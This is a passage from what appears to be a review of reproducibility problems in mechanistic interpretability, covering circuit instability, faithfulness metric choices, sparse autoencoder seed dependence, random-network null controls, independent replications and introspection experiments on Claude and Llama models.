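Standardising the evaluation metric helped more than standardising any other single choice, but the flip rate was still 59.4%. Fixing the seed made almost no difference. Fixing ablation and corruption together might help more than fixing either alone, because the interaction between them accounts for 79% of the variation in circuit size.

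Discarding specifications also affected the result. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's performance drops when the circuit is removed, rejected 13 of 3,960 specifications. Sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone, rejected 78%. Comprehensiveness therefore supplied 52% of the surviving circuits instead of the planned 25%.

Mahale's multiverse includes circuits that few analysts would present as explanations, even if every setting behind them had appeared in a published tool. A third of the circuits had just 10 edges, and circuits of that size gave the right answer on about 51% of examples. The 73.2% therefore measures what the software allows, and careful analysts would probably disagree less often. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a replication on another small model, Pythia-160M, but had not run it when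 the paper came out.

### Whether different circuits do the same job

Two circuits with few edges in common may still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In this task, a model that has read A B C D and later reads A B C should continue with D.

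The team drew the words from four frequency bands, from fairly rare to very common, and added a mixed control. For each of these five conditions, they took three new samples and ran ACDC, an algorithm that tests edges one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output. The experiment produced 75 circuits.

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands, and rarer words had larger circuits in most models. A researcher who compared only the edges might have concluded that the models use different mechanisms for rare and common words.

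To check whether the edges found in only one band were specialised for it, Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the edges common to all five conditions. The added edges helped on the other conditions 81–97% as much as on their own band, so most of their benefit was not specific to that band. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy in every model but the smallest.

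Repeated runs on the same band gave the same result. In the largest model, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three runs, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other runs' test data as on its own. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found that different-looking circuits transferred well.

To check that the transfer test doesn't always report success, the team built a case with two distinct mechanisms. They trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, depending on a cue. In six of these models, a separate ablation test confirmed that the two rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% on average, compared with 21% for circuits for different rules. This time, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

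Mahale argues that the IOI circuits are not interchangeable in this way. Pairs of them agreed on 60.3% of examples about whether the answer was right or wrong, but two circuits will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Mahale's kappa of 0.015 implies a chance agreement of about 59.7%, so the circuits hardly agreed more than unrelated ones would.

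That comparison may be flawed. The seed decides which prompts enter the sample, and Mahale does not explain how the comparison matched examples across seeds. If it paired different sentences, kappa would be near zero even for identical circuits. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even among the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. That is surprising, since one would expect many of them to fail on the same hard sentences.

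The same correction for chance agreement weakens one of Bayat Makou and colleagues' own results. They report that circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78–93% of examples. But those circuits were 88–96% accurate on average, and two circuits that accurate would agree on about 79–92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated.

The transfer tests are stronger evidence, and so is an activation patching experiment between bands, which did not depend on the discovered circuits. In the four larger models, the output followed the patched-in activity at least 94% of the time, about as often as it did with patching within a single band.

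The two studies also sampled different kinds of circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues used fixed search settings, and in the four larger models every circuit retained at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Mahale varied the settings and included circuits that barely worked. Running the transfer tests on Mahale's most accurate circuits would show whether the disagreement remains among circuits that do the task.

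### One circuit, many scores

The same circuit's score depends on how researchers test it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined seven earlier papers and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then retested the IOI circuit, which had scored 87% when Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of whole heads with averages.

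Replacing the activity on individual edges raised the score. In one version the median was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit gave the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the full model did. Taking the replacement from another sentence instead of using an average lowered the score. Some methods gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the right one.

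The score also depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Suppose the full model's lead for the right name is 4 points on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging the leads first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Scoring each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they scored each sentence first.

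A few scores on single sentences reached tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) attribute such extremes to division by a very small number in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. When a change in the prompt barely changes the full model's output, a modest error by the circuit becomes a very large percentage. They consider this mostly harmless, though it makes scores on individual sentences hard to compare.

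Other changes in score occur because the analyst's choice changes the question, so two different circuits can both be correct. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, whose correct circuit can be worked out exactly. The program computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. One edge in the transformer carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Swapping in activity from another input leaves that information intact, so the edge seems unnecessary. Replacing the activity with zeros destroys the information, so the edge becomes essential.

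An earlier evaluation of search algorithms had mixed these questions up. Its reference circuit included the edges needed when activations are set to zero, but the algorithms swapped in activations from other inputs, or approximated doing so, and therefore appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues defined the reference circuit using the same kind of swap as the algorithms and ran all three at the level of edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly. The mismatch was avoidable waste, because it made a fair comparison impossible and checking for it would have taken little effort.

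### Noise and non-identifiability

Researchers estimate a circuit from a sample of sentences, so the result depends partly on which sentences they use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this uncertainty in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. When they computed an edge's effect exactly in GPT-2 small, it varied between sentences by about half its average size. With a fast approximation that many researchers use, the variation often exceeded the average.

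Larger samples reduce this noise. If an edge's score has a standard deviation of σ across sentences, its average over m independent sentences has a standard error of σ/√m. When the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 sentences leaves a standard error of about 10% of the mean. Because a circuit either includes an edge or leaves it out, even an error this small can change the circuit if the edge's score is close to the cutoff.

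Méloux and colleagues repeated the circuit search on 100 bootstrap datasets, each made by drawing examples from the original dataset with replacement. Pairs of the resulting circuits overlapped by an average of only 56% across three models and three tasks.

Changing the settings could alter the circuits more. For a task about predicting a later year, two settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges in an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2. The circuits disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of examples, respectively, but the reported overlap implies that they shared only three edges. The same model's IOI circuits also varied, but they disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of examples, so their instability is weak evidence about circuits that work.

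Such results could come from noise or from non-identifiability, which means that even unlimited data could not single out one explanation of a network from its rivals. In an earlier study, Méloux and other colleagues enumerated the possible explanations of very small networks trained on logical functions. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, the study found many circuits that made no errors, and several valid interpretations of each circuit. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable circuits in larger models are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it.

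*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) divides non-identifiability into two kinds with different remedies. In underspecification, which mainly affects probes and SAEs, several explanations fit the available data. Researchers can reduce it by allowing only simpler explanations. In overdetermination, the network has several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small suggest this kind of redundancy. More data of the same type will not resolve overdetermination, but interventions on particular pathways may help.

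Wu and colleagues separated noise from differences in how the model handles different wording. After they improved the formula for scoring edges, circuits from different samples of the same kind of sentence overlapped at least as much as before. But on subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the differently worded sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges.

When Wu and colleagues took a circuit that encouraged plural verbs in one sentence and applied it to another, it encouraged singular verbs. This is only one case, but it suggests that some templates use different mechanisms. Different edges alone wouldn't show this, because they can perform the same function. If the mechanisms do differ, an average circuit for the whole task could fail to describe any of them well.

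These explanations lead to different judgments about waste. If a paper assigns a role to a particular edge and that edge disappears with a second sample, the claim was avoidably weak. Checking takes little compute with the fast approximations, some of which score every edge in three passes through the model. ACDC takes more, but Bayat Makou and colleagues needed only about ten GPU-hours per circuit. They recommend doing at least three runs and keeping the edges that appear in most of them.

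When several circuits work equally well, researchers waste effort if they treat the one they found as the only mechanism, or spend months explaining why another group found different edges. The work of finding one circuit is not wasted if the paper claims only that the circuit is sufficient.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across bootstrap samples exceeds 80%. This rule would catch noisy results but could also reject useful ones. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' four larger models, repeated runs on the same band had average overlaps of only 39–59%, yet the circuits were interchangeable on the task. A stability rule should therefore also include a test of whether the circuits make the same predictions.

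### Features that change with seed and size

SAEs raise the same problem, because many researchers hoped that SAE features were the basic units a model uses. If they are, two SAEs trained on the same model should learn roughly the same features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order for both and varied only the random starting weights. They then paired features across the two SAEs to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if the two features closely matched in both their encoder and decoder directions.

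Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. Two SAEs trained on Pythia shared only 42% of their features, and among nine, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. For larger SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and an automatic test rated its description as accurate. A single training run can therefore miss features that people would find meaningful.

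The 30% and 42% figures depend on how the SAEs were designed and trained. Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, while larger dictionaries reduced it. An older type of SAE was more stable than the newer TopK design, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of features were shared.

Dictionary size also changes the features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some features improved reconstruction by adding information the smaller SAE lacked, while others worsened it by duplicating information the SAE already had.

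A larger dictionary can combine simple features, as well as add missing ones and split broad ones. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can have nine features, one for each combination, and describe the same square with one. Training penalises the number of active features, so it favours the combinations, even though colour and shape are the simpler units.

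Leask and colleagues found signs of this by training a second SAE on the features of the first. The second SAE broke an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that no dictionary size is right for every purpose, and advised researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

Some of the variation between seeds may be harmless. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) found that features which reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the model's activity and preserve its predictions. The unstable features add little individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text, but as a group they lie in regions of the activity that do reappear. Two seeds may therefore produce different descriptions of the same regions without either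 being wrong.

Whether seed dependence wastes effort depends on the claim. A feature that steers a model reliably is useful even if another SAE would divide the same activity differently. A claim that a model has no feature for deception is much weaker if it rests on one SAE, because an SAE trained with another seed might have found such a feature. Training a second SAE with a different seed is an obvious check before publishing such a claim. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled distinct features from several seeds into more stable SAEs, which explained as much of the variation in the model's activity as the original SAEs did.

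## Experiments with random models and simple baselines

A finding can hold under every change of settings and still be false if the method would find something in any data. In a famous example from neuroscience, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. A common type of analysis found activity in the salmon's brain.

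Functional MRI divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and the software tests each voxel for a change in signal while the photographs are showing. The salmon scan covered 8,064 voxels, of which 16 passed the test. If each test has a 0.1% chance of a false positive, about eight voxels should pass by chance, and the probability that at least one passes is 99.97% if the tests are independent. Signals in neighbouring voxels are correlated, so false positives tend to form clumps that look like brain regions. When the team corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even when they allowed an error rate of 25%.

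The correction would have taken other researchers almost no effort, because every major analysis package included it. Yet Bennett and colleagues checked 490 brain-imaging studies from five journals in 2008 and found that 143 (29%) had not used it. By the time the salmon study won an Ig Nobel prize in 2012, the share had fallen to about 10%, according to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, though nobody knows how much of that fall the study caused.

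Some of the corrections also needed checking. In *Cluster failure*, Eklund and colleagues (2016) took scans of people at rest and analysed them as if the people had been doing a task, so any task effect found in a group had to be false. They ran three million of these analyses. Tests on single voxels had the intended 5% error rate, but tests on the size of clusters did not. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* replied that the cluster tests fail only when researchers use a low threshold for including a voxel in a cluster. That is a narrower problem, which researchers can avoid by raising the threshold.

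### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability needs the same kind of check. It treats an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher chooses which questions about the model the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation to consider, and how to score errors. The researcher then finds the explanation that best fits a limited sample of the model's activity. Like any estimate, the result needs a margin of error and a comparison with null models.

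For the comparison, the researcher runs the method on several copies of the network with random weights, or on other null models, and calculates:

p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as well as the real one) / (number of null models + 1)

With 20 null models, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048, which is just low enough for the usual 5% threshold.

The paper tries this on probes. One set of probes used the activity of BERT, an older language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. These probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random copies only at the middle layers.

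A random network still receives real text, which explains much of this. The word "terrible" gets its own vector even if all the weights are random, and a probe can learn that this vector goes with bad reviews. The film-review result therefore shows that the probe's accuracy is poor evidence that training put information about sentiment into BERT's activity, not that the information is missing. BERT's lead over the random copies grew in the later layers, so a larger sample might have shown a real difference.

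The null model has to match the claim, so to test whether Pythia-160M's layers compute where places are, the team randomised the layers but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for each token before the first layer. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. Passing them through random layers reduced that to 38%, and the trained model's final layers explained clearly more than the random ones. This supports the claim, though much of the geographic information was already in the embeddings.

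These checks take little compute, because the model needs no retraining and several kinds of null model require at most one pass through the network. Researchers had compared probes on trained and random networks as early as 2018. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from them, since its purpose is to suggest hypotheses, but not practical benchmarks, because a method can score well on a useful task for the wrong reason.

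### Saliency maps

Researchers studying image models had encountered this problem by 2018. A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to a model's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed replacing the model's weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time, and checking whether the map changes. For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the map consists of w₁ and w₂, so it must change when the weights do. The paper also proposed a test that retrains the model on shuffled labels.

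Some popular methods failed the randomisation check. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods whose maps did not depend on the model's weights or its training data. Such maps can't help debug a model, because a broken model would produce the same ones. Guided backpropagation dates from 2014, and randomising the weights required no new tools, so someone could have run the check about four years earlier.

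But the test's result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the right label. On these, guided backpropagation passed the test: it highlighted the relevant object, and its maps looked different from those of a random model. Plain backpropagation also passed. If a picture contains only one object, a trained and an untrained model may both produce maps that trace it, so failing the test on such pictures does not prove that the method ignores the model.

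### Sparse autoencoders on untrained models

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the random-weight test to SAEs, training them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. As a further control, the paper replaced the trained model's token embeddings with random noise, drawn anew each time a token appeared.

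To score a feature, a language model writes a short description of it from texts that activate it. In a separate prompt, the language model reads texts with certain words marked and judges from the description whether those words activate the feature. Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the trained and random versions had similar scores, while the noise control scored close to chance.

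In the random models, most features responded to one word or a few, such as "trainers" or "papers", even in later layers. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. The average score doesn't reflect this difference because a feature for the word "papers" is very easy to describe.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks inherit structure from the text. Suppose a token's vector x is a sum of a few meaningful parts, so that x = Dz, where z has few non-zero entries and D holds the direction of each part. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same few parts are still active, so an SAE can recover them. On this account, the parts the SAE finds are real, but it is a mistake to attribute them to the model's training. Small simulations by Heap and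 colleagues also suggest that random networks may make activity look sparser than it was. The researchers leave open which effect matters more.

Earlier experiments fit the inheritance explanation. SAEs found much more meaningful structure in transformers trained on chess than in random ones. A concept such as a knight fork depends on the relative positions of several pieces, so it may not be available in the input the way the word "papers" is.

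In 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* had already run this control on one-layer language models, and the trained model scored clearly higher than the random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. The original check was sound for the model it covered, but it would be a mistake to assume that the result held for larger ones. Pythia's untrained weights were already public in 2023, so anyone training SAEs on Pythia could have repeated the check then by training one more SAE.

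### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which decides which features are active, and a decoder, which holds the direction that each feature adds to the reconstruction. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values and trained the rest. A milder version used a "soft-frozen" decoder, in which each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

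The soft-frozen SAEs scored close to normal ones on every measure. They got 0.88 against 0.90 for how well descriptions fit the features, 0.79 against 0.85 for reconstruction, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. In causal editing, researchers change one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a soft-frozen decoder can still learn a lot. A unit vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting direction can be 0.8 times that direction plus 0.6 times any unit vector orthogonal to it, so up to 36% of its squared length can come from training. SAEs with fully frozen parts did worse: reconstruction fell to 0.58 with a frozen decoder and 0.60 with a frozen encoder, and causal editing fell to about 0.6. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

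The probing results are harder to dismiss. A probe on a single SAE feature reads the encoder's output, so the frozen encoder is the relevant control. In one comparison, probes on the frozen encoder's features had an accuracy of 0.65, against 0.70 for a normal SAE and 0.50 for guessing. Random features therefore gave three-quarters of the SAE's advantage over guessing, probably because the dictionary had 73,728 of them and some will match almost any concept by chance. Testing many voxels produced false positives in the salmon study in the same way.

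Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features and found that reconstruction scores were a poor indicator of how many features an SAE recovered. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation but recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them the most frequent ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

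Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours to train on one GPU. Adding a frozen copy would roughly double the training time of a study with a single SAE, but add little to a study that already trains dozens. The 2026 results extend Heap and colleagues' finding to a new kind of control, but Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of the measures, not of SAEs themselves.

### A patch that works for the wrong reason

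*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how activation patching, the usual follow-up to a probe, can also give a false positive. Researchers sometimes patch only one direction in a layer's activations. If the output changes as though a feature had changed, they conclude that the direction carries the feature, but this can be wrong.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers, a and b. The first, a, is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, but it has no effect on later layers. A negative b would cause later layers to produce a singular verb, but b is 0 on all real text. The model gets the information about whether the subject is singular or plural from somewhere else.

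A researcher now patches the diagonal direction halfway between a and b, copying its value from a singular sentence into a plural one. The activity moves from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the model produces a singular verb. The patch takes grammatical number from a, which doesn't affect the output, and writes it into b, which does affect the output but otherwise never carries number. As a result, the diagonal misleadingly seems to carry grammatical number. Makelov and colleagues call b's route to the output a "dormant parallel pathway".

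Patching a and b separately exposes the illusion. Patching a has no effect because later layers ignore it, and patching b has no effect because it is 0 in both sentences. These two patches take a few more passes through the model, but in a real network the researcher would first have to work out which part of the direction later layers ignore.

Makelov and colleagues say that this kind of patching needs more evidence than a change in the output, though they do not reject it. The studies they criticised were recent, so the warning came early enough to prevent much waste. More flexible versions of the method still need care, because *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which they produced explanations even for random networks.

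### Sparse autoencoders against ordinary probes

Even a real feature may not be worth finding if a simpler method does the same job. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests. Their baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the model's raw activations.

They trained both kinds of detector on 4,046 prompts, some of them disguised with jailbreaks. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The team predicted that SAEs would do better on unfamiliar data, reasoning that a detector built on a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

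Instead, the linear probe transferred better than the SAE detectors. It scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on the new ones, where the score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Detectors with about 20 features fit it, but they transferred less well to the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

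Part of the problem was that the SAEs lost information. When the team trained a linear probe on an SAE's reconstruction of the activity, the probe's score fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. A researcher who tested only familiar prompts would hardly have noticed the loss.

A linear probe takes far less compute to train than an SAE, and researchers had used probes for years. But this exact comparison could not have come much earlier, because it used Gemma 2 SAEs that Google DeepMind released only in August 2024. A rougher version on a smaller model was possible by late 2023. The result and similar failures elsewhere contributed to the team's later change of strategy.

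One of those failures came from a broader test of probes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with standard methods on many datasets, under conditions where SAEs might be expected to help, such as scarce data and wrong labels. SAE probes won on some datasets, but with enough datasets any reasonable method will win some by luck. The team therefore tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods consistently improved the combined result, and it did not.

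Kantamneni and colleagues also noted that earlier successes for SAEs had each come from one detailed example, with baselines of uneven quality. They had nearly reported more such successes themselves. In *Takeaways from Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), they say they were repeatedly "tricked by promising results for SAEs", and that the gains disappeared once they worked hard on a competing method. Their conclusions were much more negative than in a post they had published a few months earlier. This control mainly required the researchers to work hard at improving a rival method, which few people do for a method they hope to beat.

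Steering experiments gave a similar result. To steer a model with an SAE, a researcher strengthens a feature, such as one for cake, so that the model talks about cake. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and others, compared this with simpler ways to get the same effect, and SAEs were not competitive. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. Prompting takes almost no effort, requires no access to the model's internals, and was available before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. The comparison is less decisive for safety work, where a researcher may want to steer a model because its response to a prompt can't be trusted.

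### What the negative results leave standing

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that the harmful-request experiment did not test the main claims about SAEs. Even a perfect SAE, with a clear feature for every concept in the model, might not produce better detectors than a linear probe. Marks argued that the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which he saw no strong reason to expect. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people care about detecting harmful intent, so a large gap still counts against SAEs, whether they missed the concept or the model never represented it as a single concept.

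Marks is right that the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and Smith and colleagues say much the same. In hindsight, they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have won. But they had predicted before the experiment that SAEs would win, so it was a fair test of what they believed. It is weaker evidence about SAEs used for other purposes.

Of those purposes, exploration has the most support. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this and similar flaws before the comparison, which also helped the linear probe, so the final scores don't reflect the SAE's usefulness in finding the flaw. A simpler method might also have found it, since Kantamneni and colleagues uncovered similar problems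 by reading the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

Marks sees more promise in cases where researchers know what they want to remove from a model's reasoning but have no labelled data that isolates it. In earlier work, Marks and others used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it guessed people's occupations, without any labels for gender. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks took this as a sign that the task was easier than it seemed, and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones. The argument for using SAEs when no such simple fix exists still stands, but testing it requires a task where simple fixes fail.

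## Independent replications

A method can pass every control and still produce a claim that is true only of the model where it was first found. Other teams can check this by trying to replicate the claim. In the cases below, the original measurement usually held up, but the explanation often changed.

### Two accounts of one small network

Some of the simplest networks that researchers study learn a mathematical group, which is a set of elements with a reversible rule for combining them. For example, the 120 ways to shuffle five cards form a group, where combining two shuffles means doing one after the other, which is also a shuffle. A network can learn to take two shuffles as input and output their combination. The network is small and the correct output for every pair is known, so one might expect two teams to agree on how it works.

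Two papers gave different explanations of how neural networks combine two shuffles of five cards into one. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) proposed that the networks turn each shuffle into a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues (2024) proposed that the networks sort shuffles into cosets, which are equal-sized classes such as "all shuffles that move the top card to third place". If the first shuffle moves the top card to third place and the second moves the third card to fifth, the combined shuffle must move the top card to fifth, which rules out most of the 120 possible answers. A few more facts of this kind leave only one answer.

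*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions. Nobody could compare their results directly because the two teams had used different experimental methods. A third paper, by Wilson Wu and colleagues (2025), brought the two accounts into one framework and found that each was partly correct.

A simple case suggests how both could be partly right. One can write a shuffle of five cards as a 5×5 grid of zeros and ones, with a 1 in column 1, row 3 if the top card moves to third place. Multiplying two grids gives the grid for the combined shuffle. But each entry also shows whether the shuffle belongs to a particular coset, so a network that multiplies these grids is using coset information. The matrices in trained networks can be more complicated than this.

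Lan and colleagues call such ambiguity unacceptable in medicine or other uses where safety depends on the answer. Little of the work looks wasted, though, since both accounts contributed to the final one. The delay was avoidable, because the networks are tiny and either team could probably have run the other's tests on its own networks and seen where the two accounts differed.

### The same heads in a different role

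Ortu and colleagues (2024) traced the competition inside GPT-2 between recalling a learned fact and copying a contradictory claim from the prompt. For example, if a prompt says that Google makes the iPhone and ends with "The iPhone is made by", the model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025) repeated and extended the experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, published in the peer-reviewed journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR).

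The replicators added a second way to track the competing words, by converting the model's logits into probabilities. The two measures can disagree. If two words both have a logit of 5, and one rises to 6 while the other rises to 8, the first word's logit has gone up, but its share of their combined probability has dropped from 50% to 12%. The replication still supported the main claims that the competition takes place mostly in the later layers and that a small group of specialised attention heads drives it.

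Ortu and colleagues had described some of those heads as recalling facts. Wiegman and colleagues concluded instead that they regulate copying, by making the model less likely to repeat a false statement in the prompt and more likely to repeat a true one. Boosting several of these heads at once improved factual accuracy more than their separate effects would suggest, and suppressing the heads that copy improved it further.

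The new label matters in practice because someone who boosts "factual recall heads" to draw more knowledge out of a model may get little from heads that only control copying, at least when the prompt doesn't contain the answer. Only rerunning the code would have confirmed the numbers without changing the label. The study tested only GPT-2, so it doesn't show whether the competition is resolved the same way in other models.

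### Attention heads across training seeds

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asked which parts of a claim about one model should carry over to another. A claim can generalise in some respects but not others. For example, two models may both have heads that do a certain job, but those heads may or may not sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar point in training, interact with similar components, or have similar weights.

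Trott tested timing and position on a very simple component, the 1-back head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The test covered four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine training runs per size that differed only in their random seed. Each head's score was its average attention to the preceding token:

score = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)] / (n − 1)

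Here A(i,j) is the share of attention that goes from token i to token j, and n is the number of tokens in the sentence. In a four-token sentence, a head scores 0.8 if the second, third and fourth tokens put 90%, 80% and 70% of their attention on the token before them.

Across the 36 models, strong 1-back attention tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve for the strongest head in each model explained 95% of the variation over training. Larger models started earlier, rose faster and peaked higher. Position varied much more, especially between models of different sizes, and the results for position also depended on how Trott measured 1-back attention.

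A claim that Pythia models develop such a head early in training will therefore probably hold for a new seed, but a claim about a specific head, such as the third in layer 4, probably won't. Trott measured only where the heads attend, which doesn't prove how they affect the model's output. Comparing seeds of one model family is also the easiest test, and a 26-head circuit like the one for IOI could vary more. The whole analysis ran on a 2022 Mac laptop, so limited compute is a poor reason to test a claim about small Pythia models on only one seed.

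### Injected thoughts

The most heavily replicated recent finding comes from Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released in October 2025). The paper reported that some Claude models can sometimes tell when a researcher has altered their internal activity. The researcher adds a steering vector for a concept such as bread, then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. A trial succeeds only if the model says yes, names the concept, stays coherent, and reports the injection before writing the concept's name. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best settings.

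Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outsiders have to test interpretability claims about Claude on other models. If they don't find the same effect, the original result could be wrong, the replication could contain a mistake, or the effect could be specific to Claude.

#### A null result on Llama

One independent researcher did not replicate the result in Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model never met all four conditions in 400 trials with an injection, and it never reported an injection in 80 trials without one. Weak injections had no visible effect, while strong ones made the model name the concept in nonsensical text. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, but listed reasons for doubt, including testing only two concepts and using a compressed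 version of the model.

The 400 trials covered 20 combinations of concept, strength and prompt, with 20 trials for each. The chance of seeing no successes in 20 trials of one combination would be about 1% if the true success rate were 20%, as in Claude, and 36% if it were 5%.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested the same Llama model and a large Qwen3 model with 821 concepts, and both models detected injections. Llama did best with injections at layer 30, where it reported an injection in 31.7% of coherent answers and named the right concept in 12.9%. The researcher who ran the null study had concentrated on layer 84 of 126, because that relative depth had worked in Claude, and had also tried layers 70, 90 and 100. At layer 80, Lederman and Mahowald found that Llama named the right concept only 0.7% of the time. At that rate, 400 trials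 would give about three successes, and fewer under the null study's stricter criteria. The two results are therefore compatible, and the null study's researcher probably looked in the wrong layers.

The positive rates also look better than they would under the null study's rules. Lederman and Mahowald excluded incoherent answers, and for Llama they reported only injection strengths at which detection peaked at 25% or more. They found no false positives, but ran only 50 control trials for Llama and 30 for Qwen3. With so few trials, the actual rates could be as high as 6% and 10%.

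#### Detecting a thought without knowing what it is

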